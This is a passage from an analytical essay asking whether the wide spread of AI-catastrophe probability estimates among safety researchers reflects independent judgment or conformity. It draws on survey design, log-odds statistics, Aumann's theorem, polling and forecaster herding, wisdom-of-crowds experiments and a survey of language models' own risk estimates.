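The organisers changed two things at once, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from having people write odds and how much from showing them examples of rare events. Karger told 80,000 Hours that when the team removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number left. They may have no idea how small one in a million is, or they may have been using the number to mean "very unlikely". Karger compares them with Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI extinction and put the chance at about 15%.

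At the time of that interview, nobody had repeated the test on superforecasters or experts. In the discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one of the institute's employees expected a weaker effect on tournament participants, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities. The same seems true of most safety researchers. Someone who has argued for years that the risk is about 25% is unlikely to write "1 in 30 million" after reading about lightning. It is less clear that the effect would be weak among the most sceptical researchers, who may write either 0.1% or 0.0001% to mean "very unlikely".

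The best available comparison for safety researchers is between two surveys from 2020 and 2021. Bensinger let people type any probability, and the median for his question about AI systems not doing what their deployers wanted was 30%. Clarke and colleagues offered a list of 33 options, and the median for an existential catastrophe from AI was 10%, although their question covered more, including deliberate misuse. Fourteen of the options were below 10% and only two were above 90%. Bensinger argued that having so many fine gradations at the bottom made low answers seem normal to respondents. The list started at 0.0001%, and on his screen the options from about 65% upwards appeared only after three pages of scrolling, though he doubted that the order had mattered much.

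The gap has other explanations. Clarke and colleagues wrote to a different set of organisations, and only 1 of the 43 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI, against 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey. MIRI staff can't account for the whole gap, because Bensinger's median was still 26% after excluding them and respondents who named no employer. Some people may also have read "existential catastrophe" as extinction despite the definition, while "drastically less" sounds like something that could easily happen. The middle option on the list was 20%, so respondents didn't just drift towards the centre. The list may well have lowered answers, but only a survey that assigns formats at random could show by how much.

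Coarse answer bands can also hide disagreement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* used seven bands for the Harvard audience. The lowest was "under 5%", labelled "very unlikely or impossible", which groups an estimate of one in a million with an estimate of 4%. The calculations counted every answer in that band as 2.5% and every answer in the top band as 97.5%, so no two people could be more than 7.3 apart in log-odds. The superforecasters' nonzero estimates in the tournament covered about 25 on that scale, yet more than half of the superforecasters would have ticked the same box on the Harvard form. Similar answers from safety researchers on a coarse grid are therefore poor evidence that they are conforming.

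### Belief, interpretation and noise

In the earlier formula, xᵢ was a researcher's estimate in log-odds. The number that ends up in a survey, sᵢ, has two further parts:

sᵢ = xᵢ + rᵢ + nᵢ

Here xᵢ is what the researcher believes about the event that the surveyor had in mind, rᵢ is the shift caused by reading the question differently, and nᵢ is momentary noise, the part that would change if the same person answered again tomorrow. If the three parts are unrelated to each other, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up:

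Var(s) = Var(x) + Var(r) + Var(n)

We can roughly estimate how much of the spread could come from interpretation by using the four alternative answers in Bensinger's survey, which differed from the original answers by an average of 1.2 in log-odds. If half of a group used one reading and half the other, the variance from interpretation would be (1.2/2)², or 0.36. The variance of the summit's answers was about 1.8, if we estimate it from the middle half of the answers and assume a bell curve, so interpretation would account for a fifth of the variance. That is probably too high, because most of Bensinger's 44 respondents didn't say that another reading would change their number, and his question differed from the summit's.

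The width of the range shrinks with the square root of the variance, so removing a large share of the variance narrows the range by a smaller share. If interpretation and noise made up a third of the variance in the summit's answers, the middle half of the underlying beliefs would run from about 16% to 46%, instead of 14% to 50%. If they made up half, it would still run from about 18% to 43%. It's therefore unlikely that the safety leaders mostly agree and only seem to differ because of the question. The much wider ranges in lists of public figures are less reliable evidence of disagreement, since the people listed were answering different questions.

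To measure noise, a surveyor could ask the same people the same question twice, a few weeks apart. Their beliefs and their interpretations of the question would mostly stay the same, so the variance of the noise would be about half the variance of the change in their answers. But this wouldn't distinguish someone who misreads the question the same way both times from someone with an unusual belief. To tell them apart, the surveyor would also have to give each person several precise versions, such as takeover by 2036, extinction by 2100 and extinction at any time, and ask which one they had in mind when answering the original vague question.

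The Harvard survey comes closest to the first of these designs, since 89 people answered the same question before and after the event. Of these, 61% stayed in the same band, 29 people moved up and 6 moved down. Eight of the ten self-described experts stayed in the same band. Between the two answers, the audience spent an hour on the case for extinction and some objections to it, so the changes reflect both persuasion and noise. The wide bands also hide small changes. If the six who moved down did so by chance, about as many probably moved up by chance, so about 12 of the 89 (13%) would have changed band for reasons unrelated to the event. However, this was a public audience, and most safety researchers have thought about the question for longer.

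One person's answers may vary partly with who is listening. A forum user who commented on Bensinger's results recalled giving uncharacteristically low probabilities of transformative AI in two conversations with people who seemed likely to find high ones off-putting. The user hadn't done this on purpose and noticed it only afterward. An anonymous survey that repeats the same question would miss this effect, because the audience is the same both times. A researcher could test for it by asking people for an estimate in private and again in front of colleagues.

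## What spread independent reasoning would produce

Researchers who read a question the same way, and who would give the same answer tomorrow, can still give different estimates because they believe different things. How far apart independent thinkers should end up depends on where their errors come from. In the earlier formula each researcher had one error of their own, which we can now split into an error that comes from their camp and an error that is theirs alone:

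xᵢ = t + b + cₖ + uᵢ

All terms are in log-odds. As before, t is the estimate that the evidence supports and b is an error common to everyone. The term cₖ is an error common to researcher i's camp, k, and uᵢ is the researcher's private error. If the whole field learned to think about AI from the same few misleading books, the mistake is part of b. If one office relies on a poor forecasting method, the mistake is part of that office's c. A researcher who once saw an experiment go badly wrong and has overreacted ever since has a large u.

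### Why the spread can't reveal a shared error

b still cancels out when camps are added to the formula. Two researchers in the same camp differ by uᵢ − uⱼ, and two from different camps, k and l, differ by (cₖ − cₗ) + (uᵢ − uⱼ).

Suppose the evidence supports 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. One camp's error triples the odds, and the other camp's error divides them by three. Each camp has two members, one whose private error doubles the odds and one whose private error halves them. The table gives the four estimates with no error shared by all four people, and with a large shared error in either direction.

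| Error shared by all | Camp 1 | Camp 2 | Range in log-odds | Range in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% and 14% | 7% and 2% | 3.6 | 38 |
| Odds six times too high | 80% and 50% | 31% and 10% | 3.6 | 70 |
| Odds six times too low | 10% and 3% | 1.2% and 0.3% | 3.6 | 10 |

The range in log-odds is the same in every row, so even a wide spread cannot rule out a shared error or limit its size. Members of the third group seem to agree closely when their estimates are given in percentage points, but they disagree about the evidence exactly as much as members of the second group.

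The same problem arises with stock-market analysts, whose forecasts of company earnings have the advantage that the company eventually announces the answer. Barron, Kim and colleagues (1998), in *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment*, assume that each analyst combines public information, which everyone has, with some private information. They prove that disagreement between analysts reflects only the errors in the private information. The errors in the public information show up in the average forecast:

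expected squared error of the average = C + D/N

where C is the uncertainty common to all analysts, D is the variance of their forecasts and N is the number of analysts. Say 20 analysts disagree with a standard deviation of 2 cents a share, so that D is 4. If their average forecast typically misses by 0.45 cents, the squared error is 0.2, which is just D/N, and they have no error in common. If it typically misses by 3.5 cents, C is about 12 and three quarters of their uncertainty is shared. Nobody could tell which of these was true from the forecasts alone.

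AI safety researchers have no such announcements to check against. Even if a catastrophe happened, it would be a single outcome, and anyone whose estimate was between 0% and 100% could claim that it was consistent with their estimate. *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement* (Lahiri and Sheng, 2010) divides the total uncertainty in economic forecasts into the disagreement between forecasters and the variability they expect from future shocks that affect everyone. Disagreement is therefore a decent guide to uncertainty only when the environment is stable and the horizon is short, and neither condition holds for a forecast about AI up to 2100.

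With language models, researchers can change the spread of answers and measure what happens to the shared error. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, had 15 models answer 529 estimation questions whose true answers are on record. When teams of copies of one model debated their answers for three rounds, the disagreement within a team fell by 93%, while the error the whole team shared on each question fell by about 1%. Copies of one model have far more in common than human colleagues do, so those percentages don't carry over to people. But the experiment shows that a group can lose nearly all of its spread while its shared error barely changes.

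### How many independent judgments a group is worth

Shared errors also make a large group less informative than its size suggests. Let n people each have an error with variance σ², and let the errors of every pair have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If m people had completely independent errors of the same size, the variance of their average would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the equivalent number of independent judgments:

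m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) used this kind of calculation to find upper limits on how much a decision-maker can learn from dependent experts, which they described as "remarkably low".

The correlation ρ is the fraction of the error variance that two people have in common. It ranges from 0, where their errors are unrelated, to 1, where everyone makes exactly the same mistake. If ρ were 0.3, the average estimate of the 59 people who answered the 2026 summit survey would be about as reliable as the average of three people who had reasoned separately, since 59 / (1 + 58 × 0.3) is about 3.2.

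| ρ | What 59 people are worth | What any number of people can be worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | no limit |
| 0.02 | 27 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The limit in the last column is 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.3, surveying another 59 similar people would raise the equivalent number only from 3.21 to 3.27.

The value of 0.3 for ρ is an assumption, and the survey can't supply the true figure. Because b cancels out, the visible variance is the fraction 1 − ρ of the total. At the summit, the visible variance was about 1.8 in log-odds. If ρ is 0.3, the total is about 2.6 and the shared error accounts for 0.8 of it, so a typical shared error would multiply or divide the odds by about 2.4. The summit's median of 25% could then easily come from a group whose evidence supports 12% or 45%. If ρ is 0.6, the corresponding figures are 6% and 63%.

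Measurements from other fields suggest that 0.3 isn't especially high. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell. The average correlation between two people's forecasts was 0.60. They also list correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Some of these may overstate the problem, because the formula needs the correlation between forecasters' errors, and two good forecasters' answers also rise and fall together when both are right. The *Time* staff had also all received the same five pieces of information, whereas AI safety researchers choose what to read. This probably gives the researchers less in common, although they read many of the same things.

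In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert takes a weighted average of the available clues and adds some random error. Experts' estimates correlate more when their clues overlap and they weigh them alike, and less when each expert is unreliable. If researchers became more erratic, ρ would fall and the field would look more independent, even though nobody had learned anything new. For the same reason, Fortuna and Bertalanič treated a low ρ as evidence of diversity only if the shared error had fallen too.

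Camps reduce the equivalent number even when the field as a whole has no shared error. If 60 people are split into three equal camps, and camp errors make up 60% of the variance and private errors the rest, the variance of the average is 0.6/3 + 0.4/60, or about 0.207 times one person's variance. The 60 people are then equivalent to about 4.8 independent people. Adding members to the same three camps could never raise this above 5, but adding one person from a fourth camp might raise it a lot.

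### Why a wide spread is easy to get

When people estimate a risk by multiplying the probabilities of several steps, each conditional on the earlier ones, moderate differences at each step can become a large difference in the result. Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, for example, has six premises. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 0.5 ends up at 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%, while someone who gives each a probability of 0.9 ends up at 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Neither is extreme about any single premise, but the second estimate is 34 times the first. The two estimates are 4.3 apart in log-odds, compared with 5.9 for the full range at the summit.

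In this example, the two people differ in the same direction at every step. Suppose instead that each researcher is equally likely to choose 0.5 or 0.9 at each step, regardless of their other choices. Most of the differences then offset each other, and 78% of researchers end up with estimates between 5% and 16%. The variance in log-odds is 0.7, less than half of the summit's 1.8. If half of the researchers choose 0.5 at every step and the other half choose 0.9 at every step, the variance is 4.6. The summit's figure lies between the two, so a moderate tendency for people who are worried about one step to be worried about the others would be enough to produce it.

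That tendency could come from a researcher's temperament, a general view of how hard it is to control new technology, or adopting the outlook of colleagues. Small differences of opinion about the six steps would give a wide spread even if everyone had copied the steps from the same essay without asking whether they were the right ones. If the essay had left out an important way for things to go well or badly, everyone would share that error.

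Social pressure can also push estimates apart. Forecasters who agree with everyone else are easy to overlook, so they have a reason to exaggerate how their views differ. *Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) tested stock-market analysts for this. If analysts with above-consensus forecasts report what they believe, actual earnings should come out above their forecasts about as often as below. Instead, analysts' forecasts were further from the consensus than their private information justified. A safety researcher who says 2% or 90% may likewise attract more attention than one who says 25%. Estimates exaggerated for that reason would widen the spread, but they would still be responses to the group.

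Distinguishing exaggeration from imitation is hard even with decades of data. Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, applied several tests to exchange-rate forecasts made by banks and research firms between 1995 and 2024. One test pointed to herding in 86% of cases when they compared forecasters with the current consensus, but in only 44% when they used an earlier one. Other tests more often pointed to forecasters moving away from the group. Overall, they think the forecasters mostly just had different views and made different errors. *Assessing the Evidence of Macro-Forecaster Herding* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion about inflation and growth forecasts, for which the tests also contradicted each other. Several of these tests compare forecasts with what later happened, which nobody can do for AI catastrophe.

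### Why a narrow spread need not be conformity

People who share evidence and respect each other's judgment should move closer together. Suppose two researchers both start at odds of catastrophe of 1 to 9 (10%). One sees evidence that quadruples the odds, and moves to 4 to 9 (31%). The other sees unrelated evidence that halves the odds, and moves to 1 to 18 (5%). They then tell each other only their new estimates. Since each knows where the other started, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. Both multiply the original odds by 4 and by ½, giving 2 to 9, so they now agree on 18% without either having moved further than the evidence warranted.

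Robert Aumann, a mathematician and economist, proved a general result of this kind in 1976. A person's prior is the probability they give an event before seeing the evidence, and their posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Aumann's Agreement Theorem states that if two people have the same prior for an event, and their posteriors are common knowledge, then the posteriors must be equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence and have never discussed it.

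Real people plainly do agree to disagree. The usual objection is that they start from different priors, and there may be no fact about which prior is right for something as unprecedented as advanced AI. Lederman (2014), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, argues that the trouble goes further. Aumann's proof also needs it to be common knowledge that:

- the two people have this particular prior;
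- both of them update by Bayes' rule;
- anyone who knows something also knows that they know it;
- neither of them has updated on anything false.

Lederman gives examples in which weakening any one of these conditions allows two people to go on disagreeing. The people in these examples have the same prior, update correctly and haven't updated on anything false. But they lack common knowledge of this, which would require that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Lederman mentions scientists who have debated each other for decades and jurors who have sat through a long trial together. They know each other's opinions well and still disagree, and it seems harsh to conclude that some of them must be irrational.

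AI safety researchers clearly don't meet Aumann's conditions. Someone who hears a colleague say 60% may not know whether the number reflects a strong argument, a pessimistic temperament or a different definition of catastrophe. The colleague's evidence may also overlap with their own. If both researchers in the example reached 31% from the same fourfold evidence in the same report, they should stay there when they compare notes. If they reached 31% from two unrelated pieces of fourfold evidence, they should move to odds of 16 to 9, or 64%. People who simply conform would stay at 31% in either case, because they already agree. How far people should move depends on how much of their evidence they share, so pooling evidence is different from moving towards the average.

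People can also defer sensibly and still not converge, because they defer to different people. One forum user who tried to predict the results of Bensinger's 2021 survey gave an all-things-considered estimate of about 4% for the question about too little technical safety research, but expected the respondents' mean to be 14%. The user found this a bit strange, because they assumed the respondents knew more. They explained that the survey would give too much weight to MIRI, and that the opinions of people outside the field should also count.

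Aumann's theorem therefore makes a narrow spread weak evidence of conformity, since ideal reasoners might produce one too. If the spread is wide and researchers have hardly changed their estimates despite knowing each other's for years, perhaps they have good reasons to trust their own judgment more than their colleagues', or perhaps they give their colleagues too little weight, in which case their independence is making their estimates worse.

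### How strongly the spread favours independence

The following probabilities are invented for illustration, because nobody has measured how likely the observed spread would be under each account of how the field works. A field of independent thinkers would show a spread like the one at the summit with an assumed probability of 0.8. This is below 1 because clear evidence can lead independent people to similar answers. For a field in which everyone conforms strongly to a single view, the assumed probability is 0.05. If people conform only within their own camps, it is 0.4, since the result depends on whether the camps have settled far apart and whether one is much bigger than the rest.

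The spread then favours independence over field-wide conformity by 16 to 1 (0.8/0.05), and over conformity within camps by 2 to 1 (0.8/0.4). The table shows how these ratios would change the opinions of two people who started with different views.

| Account of the field | Chance of such a spread (invented) | Someone who starts out undecided | Someone who already suspects camps |
|---|---|---|---|
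| Independent thinking | 0.8 | 33% → 64% | 20% → 39% |
| Conformity across the field | 0.05 | 33% → 4% | 20% → 2% |
| Conformity within camps | 0.4 | 33% → 32% | 60% → 59% |

Both people nearly stop believing in field-wide conformity and shift almost all of that belief to independence. Their belief in camps hardly changes.

If researchers choose their numbers separately but have all absorbed the same mistaken framing, the probability of such a spread is again 0.8. The likelihood ratio is then 1 to 1, so the spread is no evidence either way.

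The 0.05 applies only to strong conformity. If conformity were milder, and everyone at the summit had moved halfway from their independent impression to the group's median, measured in log-odds, the middle half of their original impressions would have run from about 7% to 75%, instead of 14% to 50%. That is wide but not unbelievable for a question this hard. If they had moved four fifths of the way, the range would have been about 1% to 99%, which is much harder to believe. So the spread is good evidence against a field in which people mostly repeat a consensus, but it is quite compatible with one in which people move their estimates partway towards it.

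A defender of the inference can reply that the spread is impressive because it has lasted, which this argument leaves out. AI safety is a small community whose members read the same forums, attend the same meetings and often know each other's estimates, so even weak pressure to conform should add up. If everyone moved a tenth of the way towards the group's average each year, and nothing else changed, ten years would shrink the distances between their estimates to 35% of their original size and the variance to 12%. People who still disagree widely after arguing with each other for that long are probably not moving much. The summit's question also asked only for a probability, without telling people to set aside their colleagues' opinions, so respondents were free to report estimates that already took those opinions into account.

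Newcomers weaken this argument, because their varied estimates can keep the spread wide in a field that recruits quickly, even if each member drifts towards the average after joining. The argument would be much stronger if it rested on the same people's estimates over many years.

The defender can also argue that 0.4 is too high. Conformity within camps requires people to care a great deal about agreeing with their close colleagues and very little about agreeing with the rest of the field, even though they meet both. Someone who wanted approval would presumably want some from the wider field too, so the camps should drift together over time. If that lowers the probability from 0.4 to 0.2, the spread favours independence by 4 to 1. Signed estimates also fall in roughly the same range as anonymous ones, which suggests that researchers feel little pressure to give any single respectable number.

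This is a good argument against camps that are loosely defined and in regular contact, but less so if people trust and spend their time with those who already agree with them. Weatherall and O'Connor's simulated scientists responded only to their neighbours in the network, and some of those communities stayed divided indefinitely. Contact between camps could even push them further apart, if members exaggerate their differences as the stock-market analysts did. Whether 0.4 or 0.2 is nearer the truth depends on how much people disagree within each camp, because conformity there should reduce disagreement within camps but leave large gaps between them. A spread calculated for the whole field combines both kinds of disagreement.

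Even the less favourable ratio, 2 to 1, is evidence for independence. If a second, unrelated observation also favoured it by 2 to 1, the combined ratio would be 4 to 1. A defender could also make only the narrower claim that no authority or consensus dictates the number a safety researcher gives. The spread supports that claim well, because the only serious alternative is strong conformity across the whole field. But the claim covers only the numbers, and researchers could choose those freely while taking most of their reasoning from each other.

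## How much estimates vary in groups whose independence is known

Nobody knows how wide a spread of estimates conformity would leave among AI safety researchers, but measurements from other fields bear on the question. Pollsters, physicists and paid volunteers have all produced sets of estimates for which we know something about how independently people worked and how close they came to the truth.

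### Election polls

Polls are the easiest case, because chance sets a minimum on how much they should differ. If a pollster interviews n voters at random and a share p of all voters supports a candidate, the typical error due to luck is

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 1,000 respondents and an even race, the standard error of a candidate's share is about 1.6 percentage points. The standard error of the lead is twice that, 3.2 points, because each extra supporter of one candidate in the sample takes the place of a supporter of the other. If twenty pollsters publish leads that vary much less than this, they probably haven't just reported the results of twenty random samples.

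A pollster can withhold a result that differs from other polls. Just before the British general election of 2015, the firm Survation ran a telephone poll that put the Conservatives on 37% and Labour on 31%, while other polls had the two parties tied. Its chief executive, Damian Lyons Lowe, thought the figures were too far out of line and "chickened out" of publishing them, according to Survation's *Snatching defeat from jaws of victory* (2015). The Conservatives won by 6.6 points, close to the six-point lead in the unpublished poll.

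The *Report of the Inquiry into the 2015 British general election opinion polls* found that the published polls drew closer together in the final week than their sample sizes would explain. The inquiry judged this consistent with herding, meaning choices about method or publication that make polls vary less than they should, though probably not with deliberate collusion. When the inquiry team applied one weighting method to all the raw data, the final polls ranged from a 4-point Labour lead to a 2-point Conservative one. Herding may have hidden some disagreement, but the polls were wrong mainly because their samples all had too many Labour supporters, and even the range from the reweighted data missed the result.

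The final polls before Australia's 2019 election all showed Labor ahead, but the Coalition won by 51.5% to 48.5%, almost the mirror opposite of the polls, according to The Conversation's *How can Australia reduce the risk of another systemic polling failure*. The Synergia Foundation's *Australia's pre-election polls prove inaccurate* reports that the physicist Brian Schmidt put the odds against sixteen polls agreeing so closely by chance at more than 100,000 to 1. He suspected that the pollsters had unintentionally manipulated the polls.

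Calculations like Schmidt's can mislead. Before the 2024 US election, the poll analyst Nate Silver accused pollsters of herding and put the chance that random samples would agree so closely in the swing states at one in 9.5 trillion. Prospect objected that modern polls are models, not random samples. Suppose 95% of people vote for the same party as last time, and a pollster weights the sample so that each party's past voters have the right share. Chance then affects only how many switchers the pollster reaches, and the standard error falls from 1.6 points to 0.7. Two pollsters who do this can agree closely without seeing each other's work.

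The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) later tested the accusation of copying in its *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025). In swing states with at least five polls in the last two weeks, the standard deviation of the lead averaged 2.3 points in 2024, down from 3.3 in 2020 and 3.5 in 2016. Simple random samples would need about 1,900 respondents per poll to vary that little. But a pollster who copies should end up closer to the polls published beforehand than to those published afterwards, and the report found this pattern at only one firm. When the task force weighted the raw samples to the same demographics and 2020 results, their spread shrank to about what the firms had published, so similar methods were the likelier cause. The polls still overstated the Democrats' margin by 2.7 points on average, and this was the third presidential election in a row in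 which they erred in that direction.

AI risk estimates have no minimum spread of this kind because they don't come from random samples. All 59 people at the 2026 summit could have independently answered 25% without violating any statistical law. Estimates of nuclear extinction risk have no such minimum either, yet superforecasters' answers differed by orders of magnitude. The polling test can also show only that a spread is too narrow for independent samples. The argument about AI safety requires a spread too wide for conformists, and there is no formula for calculating how wide that would be.

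### Physical constants

Physicists who measure a constant of nature would seem more independent than pollsters, since they can build separate apparatus and the constant doesn't change. In 1941 Raymond Birge combined the available measurements of the speed of light and got 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. Several experiments from the 1930s had given similar figures. Today's value is 299,792.458, which is higher than Birge's by about four times his margin of error.

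Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, examined how often such misses happen. Physicists publish a margin of error with each result, so one can check whether it includes the value that later work settled on. Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% had ranges that excluded the later value, though the ranges were wide enough that only 2% should have. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share that missed was between 7% and 57%, with a median of 14%.

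These misses don't prove that physicists copied each other, since someone working alone can also underestimate their own errors. But honest experimenters can drift towards published values if they look for faults in the apparatus when a result surprises them and stop looking once they get the one they expect. A safety researcher who multiplies a chain of probabilities and gets 0.01% might likewise recheck each step, but accept an answer close to colleagues' estimates without rechecking.

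### Guesses made before and after seeing other people's

Unlike polls and physics, experiments record what each person thought before any influence. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12, seated them in separate cubicles, and paid them for accurate answers to six factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. Each student answered each question five times. Between answers, the students saw either the group's average, everyone's individual guesses, or nothing.

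The first guesses give a rough idea of how far apart people land when they work alone. Switzerland recorded 198 murders in 2006. The ordinary mean of the students' guesses was 838, and the geometric mean, which is the average taken on a logarithmic scale, was 174. If guesses follow a bell curve on that scale, as these approximately did, the gap between the two means gives the standard deviation in natural logarithms:

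√( 2 × ln(838/174) ) ≈ 1.8

One standard deviation was a factor of about six. For the other questions, the standard deviations on the log scale were between 1.5 and 2.5. At the 2026 summit, the standard deviation was about 1.3 in log-odds. The scales aren't identical, because a probability can't exceed 100% but a murder count has no upper limit, and a few wild guesses may have inflated the students' figures. Still, by this standard the safety leaders' spread isn't especially wide. The leaders know much more about AI than the students knew about Swiss crime, so their somewhat closer agreement needn't come from conformity. But their disagreement also isn't so large that only unusually independent people could have produced it.

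Once the students could see other people's guesses, their own converged, while the error of the group's average barely changed. This doesn't mean that seeing the guesses was useless to them, because of an identity that holds for any set of guesses:

squared error of the average = average squared error of individuals − variance of the guesses

Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 80 and 140, for an average of 110. If both move halfway to the average, they say 95 and 125, and the average is still 110. Their average squared error falls from 1,000 to 325 and the variance from 900 to 225, so the difference between the two, which is the squared error of the group's average, stays at 100. Lorenz's students also became more accurate individually by moving towards each other. But their guesses became less useful to an outsider, because the truth more often lay near the edge of the range or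 beyond it. The students also grew more confident relative to those who had not seen other people's guesses.

A footnote in the paper more directly about conformity reports that students' first guesses seemed to vary less when they knew others would see them, mostly on the crime questions. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that students may have expected to feel uneasy about standing out. If so, just knowing that an estimate will be public can narrow the spread before anyone has seen anyone else's.

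The finding that groups gained nothing surprised other researchers, because earlier experiments had found that this kind of feedback helps, as *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (2014) points out. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, then tested whether it matters whose guesses each person sees. They recruited people online, in groups of 40, to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats. Everyone answered three times. In 13 groups, each person saw the average guess of four others. In another 13, one central person saw the average guess of the other 39, who saw only the central person's guess. In eight control groups, people saw no one else's guesses.

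When each person saw four other people's guesses, the standard deviation fell from 0.96 to 0.55, measured in standard deviations of the independent guesses. In the control groups, it fell from 0.97 to 0.95. The table gives the error of the group's average in the same unit.

| Who saw whom | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Each person saw four others | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Nobody saw anyone | 0.69 | 0.68 |
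| Everyone saw a central person whose guess lay in the direction of the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Everyone saw a central person whose guess lay in the wrong direction | 0.84 | 1.01 |

The average improved in 12 of the 13 groups without a central person. It would have stayed the same if everyone had moved the same fraction of the way towards their neighbours. It improved because people further from the truth tended to revise more, even among people who differed equally from their neighbours. In the groups with a central person, the result depended on that person's guess. Picking someone with a good record would hardly have helped, since accuracy on one kind of question barely predicted accuracy on another.

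The guesses converged under both arrangements, so the narrower spread alone couldn't show whether a group had become more or less accurate. Almaatouq et al. (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, reanalysed four experiments with 4,002 participants and found that the network's structure isn't enough to predict the effect of social influence. The model in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) suggests that this effect depends on how varied and how accurate the guesses are before people see each other's.

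### Language models that have read the same things

Only one of these comparisons uses the AI risk question itself, and it surveyed language models rather than people. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) gave 241 models from 33 developers the exact question about extinction or disempowerment from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Kauk ran each model five times at each of its reasoning settings, collecting a probability, a 90% interval, the most likely cause and a short explanation each time.

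| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

The researchers' answers varied five times as much as the models'. This slightly overstates the difference, because Kauk averaged five answers from each model, while each researcher answered only once. Judging by how much the models' answers changed from run to run, single answers would have had a standard deviation of around 6 points, still a quarter of the researchers'. The safety leaders at the summit had a standard deviation of 24 points, about the same as the AI researchers'. In log-odds, the middle 90% of the models' answers span 1.6, less than the 1.8 spanned by the middle half of the safety leaders' answers.

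The models' answers also agreed on the cause of a catastrophe. When the question offered four possible causes, 88% of answers were loss of control over AI, 10% competitive pressure, 1% organisational failures and close to 0% deliberate misuse. The safety researchers surveyed in 2020 were more divided over how a catastrophe would happen, but the difference is smaller than it appears because three of their five named scenarios would probably count as loss of control in the models' question.

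Newer models' estimates were closer together. The standard deviation was 5.5 points for models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 for later ones, although the typical estimate hadn't changed. Some of the remaining differences were systematic. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% at the cheapest end of the price range to 13.2% at the most expensive, and models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than those from American developers. More reasoning hardly changed the estimates, but it widened the intervals, mostly by raising their upper ends.

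Kauk doubts that these are independent judgments. They probably reflect developers' choices about how models should behave, and training data that may include the survey question and its published results. Yet 10% is neither the median nor the mean of the AI researchers' answers, so the models weren't all just repeating a published answer. Only 18% of the models' explanations contained a word such as "survey", "expert" or "forecasters". The explanations may therefore reveal only some of the borrowing, as happens when people forget where a number came from.

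Kauk acknowledges other limits to the study. It used one English prompt, default settings and one interface, and a model's output is not a belief. Price is also an imperfect measure of capability. Newer models could be converging because of shared data and similar training, but the convergence would also fit models that increasingly understand what they can do. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from the training data to see whether the answers persist, which would help separate these explanations.

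Safety researchers' estimates clearly vary more than the models' do, which suggests that researchers don't form them by blending everything written on the subject. They may still borrow their views, since people who each side with a different author will differ as much as those authors do. Developers also train models to give measured answers, which might remove the extremes, and nobody trains researchers that way. The models are therefore only one example of what heavy reliance on common text can produce, and can't be used to predict how much people's estimates would vary.

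### Which comparisons fit safety researchers

The minimum spread expected of polls isn't useful here, but AAPOR's before-and-after test might be. If researchers adjust their public estimates to fit those already public, a new estimate should be closer to earlier ones than to later ones. The test works for polls because there are hundreds of them and voters' intentions seldom change much in a week. Public risk estimates are fewer, refer to different events, and often come months apart, during which AI progress may change everyone's mind. A new estimate could therefore be closer to earlier ones for reasons that have little to do with copying.

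The physicists' experience applies more to small groups than to the whole field, since the field doesn't agree. If everyone in one office says 5%, their agreement is poor evidence that 5% is right, even if they all worked it out separately.

The experiments are a better guide to the direction of the effect among safety researchers than to its size. People who see each other's numbers tend to move closer, even when they are paid for accuracy and have no reason to please anyone. In Becker's groups without a central person, the standard deviation fell by 43% after participants had twice seen their neighbours' average. That is close to the halfway movement imagined earlier for the summit, so that scenario is not far-fetched. But the volunteers had a minute per answer and no reputation at stake, whereas safety researchers have had years to be influenced and to build arguments that make them harder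 to move. The gain in accuracy is even less certain to carry over, because it depended on the least accurate people revising the most, and nobody can check whether that happens with AI risk.

Becker and Lorenz could measure influence only because they had recorded everyone's first answer. The surveys of safety researchers have no such baseline, and many respondents had probably seen someone else's estimate before giving their own.

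## How published numbers influence new estimates

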